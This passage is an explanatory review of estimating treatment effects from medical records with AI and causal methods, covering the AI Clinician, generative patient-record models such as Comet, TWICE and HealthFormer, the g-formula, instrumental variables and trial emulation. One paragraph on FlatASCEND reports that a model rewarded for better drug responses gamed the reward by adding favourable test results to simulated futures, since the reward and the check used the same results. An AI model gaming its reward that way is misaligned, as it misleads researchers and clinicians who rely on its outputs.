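All these studies used existing records to estimate how well sepsis policies would work. A prospective test could begin by running a system silently, with its advice hidden from the doctors treating patients, so that researchers could compare that advice with the doctors' decisions in real time without affecting care. This would reveal practical faults, such as reliance on laboratory results that arrive too late. Komorowski and colleagues noted that the AI Clinician had used some results before doctors could have seen them. A silent test still couldn't show whether patients would do better on the recommended doses. That would require a trial that assigned some patients to care guided by the system.

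One large trial has tested the general direction of the AI Clinician's advice, though not the system itself. CLOVERS, published in 2023, randomly assigned 1,563 American patients with sepsis and low blood pressure to either less fluid and earlier vasopressors or more fluid first. By day 90, 14.0% of the first group and 14.9% of the second had died before going home, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Giving everyone less fluid and more vasopressor therefore does not seem to prevent anywhere near half of the deaths. The AI Clinician might still help by identifying which patients need which treatment, but its estimate from patient records cannot establish that. Ren and Liao wrote in 2026 that the clinical use of such systems "remains far from reality".

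## Generative models of the patient record used to simulate treatments

The AI Clinician reduced each patient to one of 750 states. Newer systems use generative models, which work from a much longer stretch of the record. These models resemble language models but learn from medical events instead of words, and they can generate a plausible continuation of a patient's record. Researchers can also add a drug to the record and see how the continuation changes.

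### How a model continues a record

Developers first turn each record into a sequence of tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. A diagnosis takes up to three tokens. A laboratory result usually takes two, one for the test and one for the value's decile (which tenth of all results it falls in). Other tokens mark the passage of time. Part of a sequence might read: office visit, type 2 diabetes, blood sugar test, ninth decile, metformin, three to six months.

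The model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. As with LEAP, the training penalty is larger when the model gave a low probability to what happened next. But these sequences contain test results and deaths as well as prescriptions, so the model learns both to imitate doctors and to forecast outcomes.

To simulate a future, the software draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the record and repeats. Each run produces a different future, and counting across runs gives a forecast:

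Estimated risk of an event = (simulated futures in which it occurs) ÷ (all simulated futures)

If a patient has a stroke in 6 of 60 simulated futures, the estimated risk is 10%.

### Comet

Epic and researchers from Microsoft and Yale trained a family of these models, called Comet, on Epic's Cosmos database. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions, the largest of which has a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The training and test data came from 118 million patients and contained 115 billion events, more than any earlier model of this type had used.

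The researchers tested Comet on 78 tasks, including predicting new diseases, flare-ups of chronic ones and the length of hospital stays. The largest version generally did as well as or better than models trained separately for each task. For example, it predicted readmission within 30 days with an AUC of 0.770, against 0.717 for the best specialised model. It did worse than the specialised models at predicting heart attacks and strokes in patients treated for high cholesterol, and the researchers could not explain why. Larger versions nearly always forecast better than smaller ones.

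Some of these tests came close to a treatment decision. For patients starting a new diabetes drug, Comet forecast blood sugar two to four months later and the risk of heart and kidney disease over one to three years. A good score means that it predicted how patients fared on the drug their doctors chose. None of the 78 tasks tested whether it could predict how they would have fared on a different drug. Waxler and colleagues list questions such as "What if metformin were initiated today?" under future work.

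Comet also lacks information that a doctor would need to choose a treatment. The researchers left out clinical notes, allergies and vital signs such as blood pressure, and the drug tokens do not include doses.

### Seeing an order and placing one

Software can use a forecasting model to recommend treatments by copying the patient's record, adding drug A to one copy and drug B to the other, simulating many futures from each, and recommending the drug with the better results. This comparison can mislead because the model learned from orders that doctors placed for a reason, whereas the software added these orders only to compare the drugs.

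*TWICE* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses a case where this matters. High potassium can stop the heart, so doctors would not normally give potassium chloride to a patient whose potassium is high. But a blood sample can give a falsely high reading if red cells burst in the tube. A doctor who realises this has happened may still order potassium chloride for a patient who needs it.

Suppose 1,000 patients have a high potassium reading. The reading is false for 100 of them, and nothing else in their records distinguishes them from the other 900. Doctors order potassium chloride for 20 of the 100 and for none of the 900. The next reading is normal for 19 of those 20 patients and for 530 of the 980 who don't get potassium chloride. Those 530 are the other 80 patients with false readings and half of the 900 with truly high potassium, whom doctors treated in other ways.

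A model trained on these records will learn that 95% of patients with an order for potassium chloride have a normal reading afterwards, compared with 54% of patients without one. Adding the order to a new patient's record will therefore make the model forecast a much higher chance of a normal reading. If doctors instead gave potassium chloride to all 1,000 patients, and only 10% of those with truly high potassium then had a normal reading, that would be 90 of those patients and 95 of the others, or 18.5% of the total.

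The order improved the forecast because it was evidence that the first reading was wrong. An order that software inserts is not evidence of anything about the patient. The two quantities are:

What the model learns: P(outcome | history, a doctor chose to order the drug)

What a recommender needs: P(outcome | history, someone orders the drug whatever the doctor would have chosen)

They are equal if the history contains every reason for the order that also affects the outcome. Doctors must also have given the drug to some patients like this one, a condition called overlap, because otherwise the model has little relevant data to learn from. Under these conditions, inserting an order and simulating the future is a version of the g-formula, an established method for estimating treatment effects.

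### FlatASCEND

In *FlatASCEND*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) tested whether a model's responses to inserted drugs agree with what doctors already know about those drugs. They trained a small model, with 14.5 million parameters, on MIMIC-IV. For each of ten comparisons, they took up to 500 patients and cut each record just before the patient first received the drug. They then simulated 200 futures with the drug and 200 with a comparator.

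Analysing the results patient by patient made a large difference. With 200 patients, treating every simulated future as a separate observation gave p < 0.0001 for the effect of warfarin on blood clotting, while using one result per patient gave p = 0.717. Running more simulations measures the model's response more precisely but adds no evidence about patients.

The table shows the ten results. The model divides laboratory values into fifths, so an effect of +0.1 means the average result rose by a tenth of one step.

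| Drug and outcome | Simulated effect | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin on INR (a measure of how slowly blood clots) | +0.052 | As expected |
| Steroids on blood sugar | +0.119 | As expected |
| Furosemide, compared with spironolactone, on potassium | −0.061 | As expected |
| Diuretics on potassium | −0.040 | As expected |
| Vasopressors on deaths | +6.9 percentage points | As expected from prescribing habits |
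| Statins in sepsis on deaths | −0.4 percentage points | Compatible with a trial that found no benefit |
| Insulin on blood sugar | +0.104 | Wrong |
| Anticoagulants as a class on INR | −0.011 | Wrong |
| Steroids in sepsis on deaths | +1.4 percentage points | Wrong |
| Statins on blood sugar | +0.012 | Wrong (no effect expected) |

Sainsbury and colleagues count six of the ten as correct, but they separate the first four, which reflect how the drugs work, from the other two. They accept the vasopressor result because doctors give vasopressors to sicker patients, who die more often. The result is a fair description of the records, but a treatment recommender that relied on it would advise against a drug that patients in shock need, so the score for choosing treatments is closer to four out of ten.

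The insulin result has the same cause. Insulin lowers blood sugar, but doctors give it to patients whose blood sugar is high, so adding it to the record raised the predicted level. The predicted change was also in the wrong direction when the researchers trained the model on outpatient records from Stanford.

Shuffling the order of events in each patient's history roughly halved the effects of steroids on blood sugar and diuretics on potassium but left the insulin effect about the same. The model seems to have learned a general link between insulin and high blood sugar that depends little on the individual patient's course.

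The statin comparison was a negative control, but it showed a small effect (p = 0.002). Pooled trials have found that statins raise blood sugar slightly over months or years. This slow effect is unlikely to explain a change within a few days in hospital, but a drug with no known effect on blood sugar would have been a better control.

Sainsbury and colleagues also tried to correct the model's drug responses by rewarding it for better ones. On a separate set of diabetes records, the model got the direction of all three comparisons right before this training and none right afterwards. It had learned to add favourable test results to the simulated futures of treated patients. The reward and the check used the same test results, so the model could get the reward without learning anything about the drugs.

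### TWICE

TWICE is an intensive-care model with 79 million parameters. Lyu and colleagues trained it on the records of 127,332 patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. It forecasts well, with an average AUC of 0.836 across 19 tasks, such as predicting low blood pressure or death, compared with 0.834 for the best of 144 models trained directly on those tasks.

The researchers then inserted treatments in seven situations, after deciding which outcomes to measure and which way they expected each to change. In most of them, the software simulated 50 futures in which the patient got the drug and 50 in which it blocked all the drugs being compared. After the inserted order, the model simulated usual care, so the result estimates the effect of ordering a drug now and leaving later decisions to doctors' habits.

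One set of checks used side effects. Doctors rarely order a drug for its side effects, so these are less open to confounding by indication than its intended effects. TWICE predicted all four of the side effects chosen in advance. In patients with high potassium, insulin raised the risk of dangerously low blood sugar by 3.1 percentage points, while the other drugs tested in these patients raised it by at most 0.6 points. The sedative dexmedetomidine raised the risk of a very slow heartbeat by 3.3 points, about twice as much as two other sedatives did. Another sedative, propofol, lowered blood pressure as expected, but the other two sedatives lowered it just as much. The steroid dexamethasone raised the risk of high blood sugar by 10.9 points.

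The negative control was pantoprazole, which protects the stomach and should not change potassium, blood sugar, blood pressure, oxygen or heart rate within hours. It had no detectable effect on the main outcomes in patients with high potassium, low blood sugar or low blood pressure. It shifted three outcomes in ventilated patients, but by no more than 0.6 points. TWICE had therefore not simply learned that any new order is a sign of a sicker patient.

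It failed when the researchers inserted the opposite of the right treatment. They tried this in four situations, and in none did the harmful treatment make the forecast worse. In patients with high potassium, insulin, which lowers it, raised the chance of a reading below 5.5 mmol/L within four hours by 1.8 points. Potassium chloride raised it by 1.3 points. (On the outcome chosen beforehand as the main one, both effects were smaller and the one for potassium chloride could have been chance, but it still pointed the wrong way.)

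In patients with low blood sugar, inserting an order for insulin improved the forecast about as much as inserting an order for sugar. This may be partly because either order made another blood sugar test more likely, and the software counted only simulated futures that included a test. The same failure occurred with oxygen, where turning the ventilator's oxygen down appeared to help patients with low oxygen as much as turning it up. Missing measurements cannot explain that result, because 98% of the simulated futures included a measurement.

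TWICE also simulated the effect of one standard treatment in the wrong direction. In simulated patients with low blood pressure, norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, made the next reading 1.4 percentage points less likely to reach the usual target.

To test whether the generative model caused the errors, the researchers fitted a conventional outcome predictor to the same kind of records and compared its predictions with and without each treatment. The predictor did worse than the generative model. Norepinephrine appeared to reduce the chance of reaching the blood pressure target by 14.7 points, and insulin appeared to reduce the chance of a safer potassium level by 11 points. Two very different methods made errors on the same patients, which suggests that the problem is mostly in the records.

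Lyu and colleagues also compared TWICE with two randomised trials, using target trial emulation to select patients who resembled those in each trial. In the ROSE trial, an early muscle-paralysing drug did not change deaths among patients with severe lung failure. TWICE's estimate was consistent with this, with a change of 1.3 points (95% confidence interval from −2.6 to +5.1). In the RECOVERY trial, dexamethasone cut deaths among ventilated COVID-19 patients by about a third (rate ratio 0.64, from 0.51 to 0.81), but TWICE estimated hardly any benefit (risk ratio 0.95, from 0.88 to 1.04).

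The agreement with ROSE is weak evidence, because no single order changed TWICE's forecast of death by more than 2.5 points in these two tests. A model whose forecasts don't depend on treatment would match every trial that found no effect. The disagreement with RECOVERY is also hard to interpret. Only 32 patients qualified, the researchers had to identify COVID-19 from diagnosis codes recorded at discharge, and they counted deaths in hospital while the trial counted deaths within 28 days.

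### HealthFormer and 41 trial results

A much larger comparison with trials gave better results. In *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology*, Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues (2026) present HealthFormer, which they trained on data from more than 15,000 participants in a research project, not on hospital records. The data cover 667 measurements, including blood tests, sleep, diet and continuous glucose readings.

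For each published result, the researchers generated an artificial group of people with the same average characteristics as the trial's participants, added the treatment to their records and predicted the percentage change in a measurement such as cholesterol. The predicted direction of change matched the published one in all 41 comparisons, and the predicted average fell within the trial's 95% confidence interval in 30.

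The table shows some of the misses.

| Treatment and outcome | HealthFormer's prediction | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin, fall in LDL cholesterol | 24.7% | 46% |
| High-dose semaglutide, fall in weight | 8.3% | 14.9% |
| Ramipril, fall in blood pressure | 10.1% | 2.4% |
| Empagliflozin, fall in blood pressure | 9.8% | 3.1% |

Lutsker and colleagues suggest that the model underestimates the effects of the strongest drugs because few participants had changes that large and the data do not distinguish high statin doses from moderate ones. Empagliflozin, an SGLT2 inhibitor, lowers blood pressure as a side benefit. The researchers think the model's estimates for such drugs may include other improvements that happened at the same time, which would be confounding.

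HealthFormer's perfect score for direction is limited evidence of its accuracy, because all 41 published results were improvements. A model that predicted some improvement after any treatment would have earned the same score. TWICE made a similar mistake when it predicted that potassium chloride would help patients with high potassium. The test of HealthFormer would have been more informative if it had included treatments that failed or did harm.

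The sizes of the effects are better evidence, but they are percentage changes from the start of treatment, and patients often change without treatment. The 14.9% weight loss in the semaglutide trial was among people on the drug, and people on placebo lost 2.4%. A model can match the change in treated patients and still be wrong about how much of it the treatment caused.

The researchers also used HealthFormer to predict how 200 people in a nutrition trial would change over six months. The average correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.64 when the model's input included glucose readings, diet logs and clinic visits from those six months. The correlation was 0.39 when the model used only measurements from before the diet began, which are all a doctor would have when choosing a treatment.

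Lutsker and colleagues describe HealthFormer's predictions as associations that can help generate hypotheses. They do not claim that HealthFormer can compare treatments for one person.

### What controls and trial benchmarks can reveal

Negative controls can expose bias without a trial, as they did for the Stanford consultation service. But a model that ignores every treatment order would pass all of them, so they are informative only alongside positive controls, such as known side effects, which a responsive model should predict. Inserting an opposite treatment is a stricter check, because a model that has only learned that patients tend to recover after doctors intervene will pass a test with the right drug but also predict recovery after the wrong one.

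Unlike a negative control, a trial benchmark can show whether the size of a simulated effect is right. But it covers only the drugs, patients and outcomes in that trial, and simulations are most useful to doctors when no trial exists.

Passing a test for one drug is also weak evidence that a model is accurate for another, because doctors give different drugs for different reasons. They order pantoprazole as a precaution for many patients in intensive care, so the order is a poor predictor of how a patient's blood pressure will change. They order norepinephrine because blood pressure is already falling. A model could therefore pass for pantoprazole and still be biased for norepinephrine.

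A model that correctly predicts a drug's effects in one group of patients may get them wrong in another. TWICE correctly predicted that insulin could cause low blood sugar in patients with high potassium, probably because doctors were giving it to lower their potassium. But it wrongly predicted that insulin would help patients whose blood sugar was already low. A hospital would therefore need to test such a model on the specific drug and situation it planned to use it for.

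### More patients and more variables

Comet's forecasts improved with size, but a larger model would only reproduce the misleading pattern in the potassium example more accurately. More data would not correct the pattern either. With a thousand times as many patients, 19,000 of 20,000 readings after potassium chloride would be normal. The estimate would still be 95%, but its confidence interval would narrow from about 76–99% to 94.7–95.3%.

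The laboratory could correct the comparison by marking samples with burst cells. The model could then analyze patients with false readings separately, which would show that potassium chloride did not help them. No patient with a true high reading received it, so the model would still have no data on its effect in those patients. Records from more patients could help, but only if a few doctors had given potassium chloride despite a true high reading and had recorded why.

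Some useful information in the records never reaches the model. TWICE divides potassium readings into ten equal-sized groups, and the top group starts between 4.8 and 5.7 mmol/L, depending on the laboratory code. A reading of 6 and a far more dangerous reading of 8 therefore fall in the same group. Comet can process only 8,192 tokens at a time, and many patients' histories are longer. Developers could fix both problems with finer categories and longer inputs, without collecting new data.

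Notes and images could give these models more information. TWICE's data show that a doctor wrote a note but not what it contained. Lyu and colleagues think that including the text might reduce confounding, since notes record part of a doctor's judgement. How much it would help depends on what doctors write down, and in the San Francisco study of TNF inhibitors, most notes appeared to give no reason for a switch.

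Since notes may not remove all the confounding, Lyu and colleagues also propose anchoring models to evidence from outside the record, such as trials and pharmacology. For example, a developer could require that potassium chloride never lower the predicted potassium. That would remove a known error, but this approach only works when the right answer is already known, and it isn't for many choices between two reasonable second-line drugs.

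## Choosing the second drug: methods that estimate treatment effects

Trials often haven't settled which drug a patient should try after the first one fails, so researchers have developed methods for estimating the effects of the options directly from patient records. Each method relies on an assumption about what the records leave out, and the accuracy of its estimate depends on how well that assumption holds.

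### Why a second choice is harder than a first

When a patient with diabetes has taken a drug for three months, her blood sugar is both an effect of that drug and a reason for the next prescription. Epidemiologists call this time-varying confounding.

An analyst comparing two options for the next step alone can treat the response to the first drug like any other confounder, because it came before the choice. Problems arise when a comparison covers more than one decision. Most questions about a second drug do, because within a year or two the doctor will probably raise its dose, stop it or add a third drug, depending on how well the second one works.

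In an invented example, metformin has failed in 2,000 similar patients. Doctors add drug A for a randomly chosen half of them and drug B for the other half. After three months, blood sugar is still high in 600 of the 1,000 patients on A and 300 of the 1,000 on B. Doctors then add insulin for two-thirds of the patients with high blood sugar and for nobody else. The table shows how many patients had a serious complication within five years.

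| Patients | On drug A | On drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Blood sugar controlled, no insulin | 40 of 400 (10%) | 70 of 700 (10%) |
| Blood sugar high, insulin added | 80 of 400 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Blood sugar high, no insulin | 80 of 200 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| All | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) |

B prevents complications by controlling blood sugar in more patients. But an analyst who adjusts for insulin and the three-month reading compares patients within each row, where both drugs have the same complication rate, and concludes that B is no better than A. Insulin halves the risk for patients with high blood sugar, but it appears harmful if the analyst leaves the reading out, because complications occurred in 20% of the patients who received insulin and 16.4% of those who did not.

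Adjusting for the response can also create a difference where none exists. Suppose that neither drug affects complications and that nobody adds insulin. Half of the patients on each drug have a severe form of the disease that the record doesn't show. Complications occur in 40% of these patients and 10% of the others. On A, 700 patients still have high blood sugar, and 400 of them have the severe form. B lowers blood sugar more, so only 400 patients on it still have high blood sugar, and 300 of them have the severe form. Among patients with high blood sugar, the complication rate is then 27% on A and 32.5% on B. B looks harmful because patients whose blood sugar stays high despite the stronger drug are more likely to have the severe form than those whose blood sugar stays high on A.

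### The g-formula in two stages

The epidemiologist James Robins published the g-formula in 1986 to deal with this problem. It takes the decisions in the order in which they occur. For two decisions, with the response to the first drug in between, it is:

Risk under a strategy = Σ over responses l of P(l | first drug) × P(bad outcome | first drug, l, next treatment under the strategy)

Here "first drug" means the first one in the comparison, A or B. Suppose the strategy is to add insulin whenever blood sugar is still high after three months. The risks are:

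Starting with A: 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.16

Starting with B: 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.13

The formula preserves B's benefit because it uses each drug's own share of patients with high blood sugar, 60% for A and 30% for B. If nobody received insulin, the risks would be 28% for A and 19% for B. In the example with hidden severity, the formula correctly gives 25% for both drugs, because severity affected blood sugar and complications but not the doctors' choices. In real records the first choice isn't random either, so the analyst has to apply the formula separately to each group of patients with the same recorded characteristics and then average the results.

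One finds the best strategy by working backwards from the last decision. Insulin cuts the risk from 40% to 20% for patients with high blood sugar, so the last decision should be to add it for them. If these patients will get insulin, B is the better drug to start with, with a risk of 13% against 16%. The AI Clinician used policy iteration for the same purpose, over a much longer series of decisions.

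In *Using Machine Learning to Improve Control for Confounding*, Trenou, Mésidor and colleagues (2025) explain that this kind of analysis requires overlap at every decision and a record that contains every confounder. In their simulations with two decisions, combining several machine-learning methods to model doctors' choices usually worked at least as well as ordinary regression, and often better when those choices followed a complicated pattern. These models still cannot adjust for a missing confounder, and one could be missing at either decision.

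### Adding a drug to levodopa

Levodopa, which the body converts into dopamine, is the most effective drug for the movement symptoms of Parkinson's disease. As the disease progresses, the effects of levodopa may wear off between doses. Doctors then often add a dopamine agonist, which imitates dopamine, or an MAO-B inhibitor, which slows the breakdown of dopamine. They have little guidance on which drug suits which patient.

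Pham, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *An application of weighted support vector machines to individualized second-line therapy selection*, tried to learn a rule for choosing which drug to add to levodopa. Their data came from two randomised trials and a follow-up study. The trials had tested creatine and an experimental drug, and researchers stopped both early because the treatments were not working. Doctors chose the added drug without randomisation, so the data are observational for this question.

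Only 84 patients qualified based on a study visit in the 90 days before they started the second drug, and 121 based on a visit in the 180 days before. The outcome was the yearly change in a motor score that ranges from 0 to 108, where higher is worse. Clinicians measured it about a year after the patient started the drug.

The first analysis used outcome-weighted learning, which searches for the rule with the lowest cost:

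Cost of a rule = Σ over patients whose drug differs from the rule's choice of (outcome ÷ probability of receiving the drug they received)

In this formula, a higher outcome is better. Suppose a patient improved by 10 points on an agonist and had a 50% chance of receiving it. A rule that would have given her an MAO-B inhibitor receives a penalty of 20. If she had improved by only 2 points, the penalty would be 4. The method therefore resembles imitating the doctors' choices, but with more weight on patients who did well. Dividing by the probability keeps the method from favoring the more popular drug just because more patients took it.

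The resulting rule is a weighted sum of 13 characteristics, such as age, sex, levodopa dose and involuntary movements. The rule recommends one of two drugs depending on whether the sum is positive or negative. A doctor can read the weights, as Caruana's team could with the pneumonia model.

This analysis assumes that no confounder is missing, which is doubtful here. Only 12% of the patients started the second drug on the day staff recorded their condition, and 60% started it at least 20 days later. Some may have got worse in between, and their doctors would have known.

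### Using a hospital's preference

The second analysis tried to avoid that assumption with an instrumental variable. A common choice is a hospital's preference for one drug. The variable must influence which drug patients get, affect their outcomes only through that drug, and be unrelated to any unmeasured confounders. Analysts can check only the first of these conditions from the data.

Suppose two hospitals have similar patients. One gives 80% of them an agonist and the other gives 30%. A year later, the average motor score has worsened by 3 points at the first hospital and 4 at the second. The simplest instrumental-variable estimate is:

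Effect of the drug = (difference in average outcome) ÷ (difference in the share of patients receiving it)

This gives 1 ÷ 0.5, so the agonist prevents 2 points of worsening. The analysis compares all the patients at one hospital with all those at the other, so it doesn't require knowing why a particular patient got the drug. However, the estimate applies to patients whose drug would depend on which hospital they attended, and not necessarily to those who would get an agonist anywhere. It is also wrong if the hospitals differ in another way that affects the outcome. If better physiotherapy at the first hospital accounted for the whole 1-point difference, the formula would still give an estimate of 2 points for a drug that had no effect. If prescribing differed by only 10 percentage points, the estimate would be 10 points.

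Pham and colleagues estimated how strongly each trial centre favoured agonists, after adjusting for its patients' characteristics, and split the centres into two groups at the median. They used this grouping as an instrument in outcome-weighted learning. They trained each rule on 70% of the patients and tested it on the rest, repeating this 360 times with different random splits. The table shows how much better (positive) or worse (negative) patients' yearly change in motor score would be under each rule than under their doctors' choices, with 95% confidence intervals.

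| Strategy | Visit within 90 days (84 patients) | Visit within 180 days (121 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule assuming no missing confounder | −3.11 (−22.23 to 16.01) | −3.00 (−16.44 to 10.44) |
| Rule using the instrument | 1.18 (−13.02 to 15.38) | 1.10 (−7.82 to 10.02) |
| MAO-B inhibitor for everyone | 0.60 (−10.48 to 11.68) | −0.02 (−7.42 to 7.38) |
| Agonist for everyone | −1.67 (−16.83 to 13.49) | −1.93 (−14.71 to 10.85) |

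Pham and colleagues write that the instrument-based rule outperformed the others, but acknowledge that the improvement was not statistically significant. The intervals are so wide that the ranking could easily be due to chance. In the smaller group, the average motor score before the second drug was 18.4, and the data are compatible with the rule making patients anywhere from 13 points worse to 15 points better. Men were more likely than women to get an MAO-B inhibitor under the instrument-based rule, but less likely under the rule without the instrument. None of the weights in either rule was statistically distinguishable from zero.

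The better score of the instrument-based rule isn't independent evidence that the instrument worked, because the researchers used the same instrument to calculate the scores. The instrument may also be affected by hidden confounding. The two trials enrolled patients at 45 and 65 sites, so many sites may have contributed only one or two of the 121 patients. For a site with only one patient, the estimated preference depends on that patient's own prescription, including any unrecorded reason for it.

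The researchers also warn that centres may differ in how they rate symptoms or manage patients, which could affect the score directly. They lacked genetic data, left out other types of add-on drug and did not test the rules on patients from another source. They call the study a proof of concept. It shows that the calculation is possible, but it offers no basis for choosing a drug for any patient.

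A hospital's preference is more promising where there are many patients per hospital and real disagreement between hospitals. To look for such disagreement, Soff, Benz and colleagues sent identical patient descriptions to 314 certified bowel cancer centres in Germany, Austria and Switzerland (*Heterogeneity of treatment preferences in the absence of guideline recommendations*, 2025). For one patient with stage II colon cancer, 39% of the 123 centres that replied preferred a combination of chemotherapy drugs, 28% a single type and 33% none. Where guidelines gave a clear recommendation based on good evidence, the centres mostly agreed.

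Every centre considered the same patients, so differences between patients cannot explain the split. This supports the first condition for an instrument in the situations where doctors most need help. But centres that prefer more chemotherapy may also differ in their surgery or follow-up care, and the survey couldn't rule that out.

### Annotating the notes

Another approach is to recover missing confounders from doctors' and nurses' notes. Software can convert the notes into numbers for a model to use, but the conversion may lose details that influenced the doctor. *Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records* (Arno and Demeester, 2025) proposes that experts mark the relevant details, such as a cough or fever, in the notes of patients in the training data. The marked details are mostly facts about the patient, not the doctor's stated reasons.

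The analyst uses the marked details and the rest of the record to estimate how treatment effects vary. A second model learns to predict those effects from the record and the converted notes alone, so nobody has to annotate the notes of new patients. The method works only if the notes mention every confounder missing from the rest of the record and the experts mark them correctly. This assumption is weaker than requiring the coded data to contain every confounder, but it can still fail because doctors don't write everything down.

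Arno and Demeester tested the method on 10,000 artificial records, for which they had set the true treatment effects. When trained on 4,000 of them, the method had a typical error of 0.53, compared with 0.58 for the best method without annotations. The researchers used the true symptoms as perfect annotations instead of involving experts, then made the annotations worse to see how much quality mattered. Removing a single confounder eliminated the method's lead in ranking patients by expected benefit. When they replaced a quarter of the annotations with random values, the method fell slightly behind.

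They also applied the method to real intensive-care records to decide which patients should receive antibiotics. The 10% of patients it ranked highest overlapped little with the 10% chosen by a similar method without annotations (a Jaccard score of 0.16). The records could not show which list was better.

### Assuming a limit on what is missing

Sensitivity analysis accepts that a confounder may be missing and calculates how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. In the simplest case, an unrecorded trait multiplies a patient's risk by R and is more common among patients on one drug than the other. If the drugs have the same effect, the trait alone will make their risks differ by this ratio:

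Ratio of risks = [1 + p₁ × (R − 1)] ÷ [1 + p₀ × (R − 1)]

Here p₁ and p₀ are the shares of patients on each drug who have the trait. In the earlier hypertension example, the heart attack rate was 7.2% on amlodipine and 4.8% on thiazides, a ratio of 1.5. If frailty triples the risk, and 40% of the amlodipine patients and 10% of the thiazide patients are frail, the formula gives 1.8 ÷ 1.2 = 1.5, so frailty explains the whole difference. If only 20% of the amlodipine patients are frail, the result is about 1.17, and thiazides still look better.

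An analyst has to assume a limit on the strength of the missing confounder, which can't be estimated from the records. Doctors can help by judging whether an unrecorded influence that strong is plausible. The method also addresses only confounding. In the stroke study, a similar calculation suggested that only an extremely strong confounder could explain the policy's apparent gain, yet the gain mostly disappeared when Rhee changed the reward.

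*From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues, 2025) describes a recommender that accounts for this uncertainty. For each patient, the software calculates a range of possible treatment effects, allowing for both chance and a chosen amount of hidden confounding. If the range includes zero, it makes no recommendation and leaves the decision to the doctor. It also defers when nearly all similar patients received the same treatment.

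*The Medical Deconfounder* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced an earlier method that was meant to adjust for hidden confounders without an instrument, annotations or an assumed limit. It is based on the idea that a hidden trait affecting several prescriptions should leave a pattern in them. For instance, a patient who struggles to pay for medicines may get older, cheaper drugs for every condition. The software infers a substitute for such traits from each patient's drugs and adjusts for it. The paper described the substitute as guaranteed to capture every confounder that affects more than one drug, and reported more accurate estimates than older methods on simulated data.

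Other researchers, including Alexander D'Amour and Elizabeth Ogburn, published counterexamples to the theory behind the method. The same prescriptions and outcomes can arise from a useful drug with one pattern of hidden confounding or a useless drug with another, so the data may not be enough to tell whether the drug works. If a patient's drugs determine the substitute exactly, there is also no overlap, because patients with the same substitute all take the same drugs. Even the original guarantee didn't cover a confounder that affects the prescribing of only one drug, such as frailty that makes doctors avoid thiazides.

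### When the outcome is another prescription

A fair comparison of drugs can still mislead if the outcome is a poor measure of whether they worked. In the Parkinson's trials, a clinician scored each patient's movements, but coded records of depression seldom show whether the patient feels better. Researchers who studied 81,630 adults with depression at two Boston medical centres therefore counted an antidepressant as successful if the patient stayed on it for at least 90 days, with a valid prescription for at least 80% of that time.

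This is a reasonable shortcut, because doctors and patients tend to continue treatments that work and stop those that don't, but it also measures how doctors practise. Suppose two doctors each prescribe an antidepressant to 100 patients, and it helps 50 of each doctor's patients. One doctor sees everyone after six weeks and switches the 50 who are no better. The other renews every prescription for six months without asking whether the drug helped. By this measure, the drug's success rate is 50% with the first doctor and 100% with the second. If the second doctor prefers a particular drug, that drug will look better than it is. A recommender trained on this outcome would partly imitate doctors, because it would learn to suggest the drugs they leave alone.

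The Boston models had an AUC of about 0.66 for predicting whether a patient would stay on an antidepressant. Models for individual drugs did no better than a general one. This may be because antidepressants work about equally well on average, or because staying on a drug depends more on the patient and the doctor than on which drug it is. The researchers acknowledged that their outcome differs greatly from the usual trial outcomes, such as recovery or a halving of symptoms.

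### Harrell's objection

The biostatistician Frank Harrell doubts that EHR data can settle which treatment works better. In *EHRs and RCTs*, a 2017 blog post, he imagines an investigator who spends $2 million on a nearly perfect observational study. Five experts list the patient characteristics that doctors use to choose the treatment, and trained nurses record all 18 of them. The investigator then discovers a strong confounder that none of the experts had thought of. Harrell asks how ordinary records could succeed where such a study fails.

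He also calculates what a small bias costs. Suppose researchers want to know how much more one drug lowers blood pressure than another, and patients' readings have a standard deviation of 8 mmHg. With m patients on each drug, the expected squared errors are:

Randomised trial: 128/m

EHR study with a bias of 2 mmHg: 128/m + 4

The EHR study's squared error never falls below 4, however many patients it includes. A trial reaches that level with 64 patients, 32 on each drug.

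The arithmetic is right, but the 2 mmHg bias is an assumption. A bias of that size won't change the choice if one drug lowers blood pressure by 10 mmHg more than the other, but it could reverse the choice if the true difference is 1 mmHg. Reasonable second-line drugs often differ only slightly in how much they lower blood pressure, so Harrell's objection is especially relevant to them.

Harrell suggests instead taking the relative effect of a treatment from a trial and using records to predict the patient's risk. Suppose a trial gives drug B a hazard ratio of 0.8, meaning that at any time the rate of bad outcomes is 20% lower than on drug A. If a patient's three-year risk on A is 10%, B would cut it to about 8%, and if it is 40%, B would cut it to about 34%. Records are good for predicting risk when they are complete and accurate. But the method requires a trial of the same two drugs, and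 it assumes that the relative effect is similar for all patients unless the trial shows otherwise.

### How often emulations agree with trials

Researchers can estimate how large the bias usually is by repeating existing trials using patient records. The RCT-DUPLICATE project did this for 32 trials, using three American insurance claims databases. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, report that the project's results had a correlation of 0.82 with those of the trials, rising to 0.93 for the 16 trials whose design the researchers could copy more closely.

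This is strong evidence that records can sometimes give the right answer. But the project chose trials that claims data seemed able to reproduce, as Heyard and colleagues explain in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, and the researchers picked out the 16 closer matches after seeing the results. Heyard's group found that three features of the trials accounted for much of the disagreement: treatment that started in hospital, patients having to stop an existing drug when they joined, and drugs that took a long time to work. The second is a particular concern in follow-on treatment, where patients often stop one drug to start another.

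Wang and colleagues reviewed a wider range of such comparisons, 106 in all. The correlation was only 0.58, rising to 0.83 for the 62 closer matches. By the most lenient of their main tests, 79% of the emulations agreed with the trial. This test uses the following number:

Z = (trial estimate − emulation estimate) ÷ √(trial variance + emulation variance)

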